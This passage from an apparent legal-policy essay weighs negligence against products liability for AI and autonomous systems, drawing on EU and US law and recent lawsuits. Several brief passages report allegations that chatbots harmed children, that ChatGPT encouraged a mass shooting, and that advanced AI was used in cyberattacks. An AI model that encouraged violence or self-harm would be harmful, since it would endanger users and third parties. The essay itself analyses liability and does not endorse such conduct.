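Judging the decision therefore helps victims, but it does less for safety. Makers would still lack foresight and control, the problem that worried Chagal-Feferkorn about products liability. They could still estimate how many unreasonable decisions to expect, set money aside and decide whether the system was worth selling. That gives them a real reason to care about safety, but a less targeted one than the threat of liability for a flaw they know how to fix.

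### Equal rules and unequal treatment

Even if the law held people and algorithms to the same standard, victims and judges might still treat them differently. In a survey experiment on autonomous vehicles, people were significantly more likely to sue an algorithmic driver than a human one, although negligence applied to both. Aversion to algorithms is one explanation. If people behave this way after real accidents, self-driving cars that cause no more harm than human drivers would still face more claims and cost more to own, which could slow their adoption.

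Judges seem to have a similar tendency. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for an accident in identical circumstances. For identical injuries, they awarded an average of $340,000 if an autonomous vehicle had caused the accident and $243,000 if a human-driven one had, according to the researchers' account in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The researchers think the extra liability might be reasonable, because autonomous vehicles crash when expert engineers plan poorly, while human drivers crash through ordinary inattention. They think the higher damages probably reflect hostility to a new technology.

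Those awards are about 40% higher for the algorithm than for the human driver. If victims also sued over the algorithm's accidents 10% more often (an invented figure) and won the same share of cases, its expected cost per accident would be 1.4 × 1.1, or about 1.5, times the human driver's.

This is not a good reason to prefer products liability, because the same victims would bring those cases and the same judges would decide them. Some of the difference in lawsuits may be sensible, since a company can usually pay more than a driver. But the unequal treatment does weaken the 2018 argument, because a shared standard could leave much of it in place. A standard based on accident rates, like Diamantis's, would give judges less room for bias when they decide who was at fault, though not when they set damages.

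## Balancing innovation against safety and compensation

Liability can make people less safe by keeping useful products from them. Chagal-Feferkorn takes two examples from the legal scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell. On their account, products liability raised the price of the DPT vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, so sharply that vaccination fell well short of what was needed. In aviation, litigation costs drove up prices, and leading manufacturers suspended production. Chagal-Feferkorn fears a similar chilling effect on thinking algorithms. She also doubts that products liability always serves victims well.

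### Higher prices without much more safety

Some increase in price from liability is desirable. If the price of a driverless car reflects the harm it is likely to do, people have a reason not to send it on joyrides. But the maker has to predict that harm to price it. Chagal-Feferkorn argues that a maker that can't foresee or control its system's choices can't predict its legal costs either, so it may delay the product or charge too much. It also can't do much to prevent the accidents, so customers pay more for a system that is hardly any safer.

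The loss is greatest when the system already outperforms people, because customers who balk at the price fall back on something worse. Suppose that a diagnostic system makes a fatal mistake with one patient in 1,000 and physicians make one with three in 1,000. (These figures are invented.) Among 100,000 patients:

- If everyone uses the system, 100 people die.
- If liability makes the system so expensive that a quarter of the patients go back to physicians, 75 + 75 = 150 people die.

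In the second case, liability would have to cut the system's own deaths from 75 to 25 just to bring the total back to 100. A maker that doesn't know why its system fails is unlikely to manage that. But if only 2% of patients went back to physicians, the total would be 104, and a 4% cut in the system's error rate would bring it back to about 100.

The argument therefore depends on how much liability slows adoption, which Chagal-Feferkorn does not estimate. The vaccine and aviation examples suggest that the effect can be large, but other scholars dispute Polinsky and Shavell's case against products liability, and Polinsky and Shavell themselves stress that the strength of that case depends on the product. The number of lawsuits is also hard to predict. Chagal-Feferkorn reports a common expectation that claims will multiply as machines replace people, but also the opposite view that safer machines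 will cause fewer accidents and so fewer lawsuits.

### How much reaches the victim

A victim who wins a products liability case may receive only part of what the maker pays. Chagal-Feferkorn cites Polinsky and Shavell's review of empirical studies, which found that plaintiffs receive 37–57% of what defendants pay. Many people with smaller injuries never sue because a lawsuit would cost more than they could hope to win.

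Suing costs even more when the system replaces a professional. A woman suing over a robot vacuum that caught her hair would need a coding expert to show that the maker could have programmed it more safely. A patient suing over a robo-doctor would probably need a physician to testify as well, and the maker would bring its own experts. Lawyers in these cases usually work for a share of the winnings, so they must decide whether a case is worth the expense.

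For example, suppose a lawyer would receive a third of a $90,000 award and has an even chance of winning. The expected fee is $15,000. If the lawyer has to pay one expert $10,000, the case may be worth taking. With two experts at that price, the lawyer would expect to lose $5,000, before counting time spent.

The expense of expert witnesses is a good reason to worry about lawsuits, but a weaker reason to prefer negligence to products liability, because a patient who sues a human physician needs an expert too. The reasonable algorithm standard might remove the need for a coding expert, since the court would examine the diagnosis rather than the software, but the patient would still need a medical expert. No-fault insurance would avoid more of the expense.

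Unpredictability also counts in favor of products liability at first. Insurers may refuse to cover a new system that nobody can predict, or may charge very high premiums, and people whose losses are uninsured have more need to sue. Chagal-Feferkorn concludes that victims need products liability more while a system is new. The need fades as data on losses accumulate, because insurers only have to predict total claims, not each decision. With medical systems this could take many years, since some injuries appear long after treatment. Once insurance is available, the high cost of litigation matters more, and unpredictability again counts against products liability.

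She seems to treat two kinds of insurance as one. A patient's health insurance generally pays for treatment whether a person or a machine caused the injury. The insurance that becomes scarce is mainly the maker's liability insurance, which is the subject of the passage she quotes in support. If a small company has no such insurance and little money, the right to sue it will not help the victim much.

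### Incentives for makers and users

Liability can also affect how carefully people use an algorithm. In *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) built an economic model of algorithms that advise a person who makes the final decision. The maker chooses the algorithm's accuracy and price. A user, such as a physician, buys its prediction and can then make an extra effort to judge what is at stake, for example whether this patient would benefit from an intensive treatment. If the physician acts on a wrong prediction, the patient may suffer.

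Holding physicians strictly liable works well when they know how accurate the algorithm is. They will pay more for an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes, so the maker has a reason to build one. But people often trust algorithms too much, and the maker can then profit from selling a worse product.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a wrong prediction does $1 million of harm, and that the maker could cut the error rate from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 by spending $600 more per prediction. The improvement is worth making because it prevents $1,000 of expected harm per prediction. A well-informed physician who was liable for the harm would pay up to $1,000 more per prediction for it. But a liable physician who thought errors were only 40% as common as they are would pay at most $400 more, which is less than the maker's added expense, so the maker would not make the improvement.

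Strict liability for the maker solves this problem, because the maker would spend $600 to avoid $1,000 in damages. But the physician then no longer pays for mistakes, and so has no financial reason to make the extra effort. If that effort is worth making, Obidzinski and Oytana find that dividing liability between the maker and the physician can be better. If it isn't, strict liability for the maker gives the right incentives.

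They find that a negligence rule generally does best. A court sets a minimum level of accuracy. If the maker meets it, the physician is liable, and if the maker falls short, it pays for all the harm. The maker has no reason to fall short, because a maker liable for all the harm would want to build an algorithm at least that accurate anyway. The physician still has a reason to be careful.

A court may not know where to set the minimum quality standard for the algorithm. If it is too low, physicians who trust the algorithm too much will not notice its poor quality. If it is too high, the maker may prefer to ignore it and pay damages, which removes the physician's reason to be careful. Makers may also misjudge what the standard requires if it is vaguely worded, and a court may struggle to tell careless development from biased training data or misuse by the physician.

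These results give Chagal-Feferkorn only partial support. The model's negligence rule sets a minimum for the algorithm's overall accuracy, so it is closer to a test of the design than to her reasonable algorithm standard, which concerns a single decision. When a robo-doctor replaces the physician, there is no human effort to preserve, so the model's main objection to strict liability for makers does not apply to the systems for which she most doubts products liability.

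However, the model leaves out the two problems that worry her most. It assumes that a maker can always improve accuracy by spending more, and that a user without the algorithm makes a choice that harms nobody. If the alternative is a physician who makes more mistakes, keeping the algorithm off the market leads to deaths that the model does not include.

### Sharkey's case for products liability

Chagal-Feferkorn treats a maker's ignorance of what its system will do as a reason for caution about liability, whereas Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, treats ignorance about risks as a reason to impose it. Sharkey would combine regulatory review with lawsuits for AI, as is done for drugs. A regulator reviews a drug before it goes on sale, but new risks nearly always emerge once a larger and more varied population takes it. The threat of lawsuits gives the company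 a reason to keep looking for those risks and report them, and the regulator can then impose new requirements.

Chagal-Feferkorn argues that early regulation may threaten innovation more than liability does. A regulator that knows little about a new technology could easily impose the wrong rules and stifle it. Products liability can serve in the meantime, since in theory it leads makers to take only the precautions that are worth their cost, and it produces the information that regulators need.

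Sharkey also argues that products liability can suit systems that learn after they go on sale. In one case, the US Supreme Court allowed workers to sue a turbine maker for failing to warn them about asbestos in parts that another company had added later. She infers that an AI developer cannot ignore what its model does after release, even if it tested the model beforehand. More broadly, she argues that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

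Chagal-Feferkorn and Sharkey disagree most clearly about the reports that makers receive from users after a sale. In describing the chilling effect, Chagal-Feferkorn treats these reports as a burden, because each new risk they reveal can create a duty to warn and another ground for a lawsuit. Sharkey sees getting makers to collect and act on such reports as one of the main benefits of liability.

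How much a report helps depends on what the maker can do with it. If an app tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, the maker can add a warning or block such questions without understanding the error. If a robo-doctor gives too little weight to one patient's allergy, the maker may learn little from the report about how the system will treat the next patient. Chagal-Feferkorn accepts that makers can improve systems by trial and error when they can measure the results. She could therefore accept much of Sharkey's argument for those systems and still doubt it for the rest.

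### The European rules on software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes companies liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. It covers products put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026, a date that the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed from December 9. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning.

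Several of the rules would help the victims Chagal-Feferkorn worries about. Once a victim presents a plausible claim, the company must disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the victim needs to show only that a defect is likely, and the court will presume it exists unless the company proves otherwise. A patient suing over a robo-doctor might therefore need less expert testimony, and a lawyer might be more willing to take the case.

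The European Union also made concessions to innovation. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. It also lets a company escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is harder to prove than that the company itself did not foresee the problem, so a company would not escape liability just because its system's choice surprised it.

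Chagal-Feferkorn could reply that easier proof makes the chilling effect worse. If a maker has no practical way to prevent a kind of harm, a rule that helps more victims win will raise the maker's costs without making the system safer. The directive compensates those victims, but only for certain losses: death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files. Someone who lost money because of an AI system's bad tax advice would have no claim under it.

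The European directive leaves in place national laws that make people liable on other grounds, so a victim could still bring a negligence claim where national law allows one.

### American lawsuits over apps and chatbots

American law is less settled. Lubin (2024), in *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs*, surveyed all 50 states and found widespread inconsistency over whether software is a product. He argues that this inconsistency favors developers over consumers. But uncertainty also hurts developers, and Chagal-Feferkorn fears that unpredictable liability, among other things, will delay new technology. A clear rule, even a stricter one, might discourage innovation less than an unclear one.

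Courts have increasingly let product claims against apps proceed. *From Dolls to Downloads* (Johnson, 2025) describes a case against Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed. Parents whose sons died in a high-speed crash alleged negligent design, because users widely believed that the app would reward them for going over 100 miles an hour. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed. In litigation over social media addiction, another federal court did the same for claims about particular features, after considering, for example, parental controls and obstacles to closing an account.

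These rulings did not establish that the products were defective. As Johnson noted in June 2025, most of the cases had only reached the point where plaintiffs could pursue their claims. That was also true of the ruling against Character.AI, and the company later settled, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026). A settlement can compensate a family without establishing what the law requires of other companies.

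The rulings also conflict less with Chagal-Feferkorn's views than they seem to. The maker of a speed filter chose to include it and could remove it. The product claims against Character.AI likewise concerned design choices, such as failing to check users' ages. Makers can foresee and control such features, so liability gives them a reason to fix any flaws. Adding an age check need not make the underlying model less capable.

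It is harder to decide what a company should have foreseen about a particular conversation. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

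According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties have called for broader civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI that others misuse or that carries out cyberattacks. They argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent such harm. Chagal-Feferkorn would ask how much of that harm the companies can prevent.

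### Leniency and the exception for children

In her 2026 interview with Dudley, Chagal-Feferkorn left open the choice between products liability and negligence, but said that some harms "may warrant a lenient approach" for the sake of innovation. She made an exception for children because, she said, they are especially vulnerable, the harm can include self-harm and lasting damage to mental health, and it could affect every child in the country.

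She called for "stricter intervention" and named regulatory measures that include banning certain content, intervening in how a chatbot responds when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm, and reminding users that they are not talking to a person. These measures are not a form of strict liability, and none would by itself change who pays after a child is hurt.

This position fits her earlier account of foresight and control. A company may not be able to predict what its chatbot will tell a lonely teenager, but it can build in a reminder or a response to talk of suicide, and it knows in advance what the rule requires. Such rules can also make lawsuits easier to win. Under the European Union's directive, for example, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

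Chagal-Feferkorn pointed Dudley to "sandboxes" as a way to protect the public without stifling innovation. In a sandbox, companies and regulators test new technology together, sometimes with exemptions from existing laws. She also wants engineers to learn to spot legal and ethical problems before they release a system, so that fewer people are hurt. She did not say whether a company testing its system in a sandbox should still have to compensate the people it injures.
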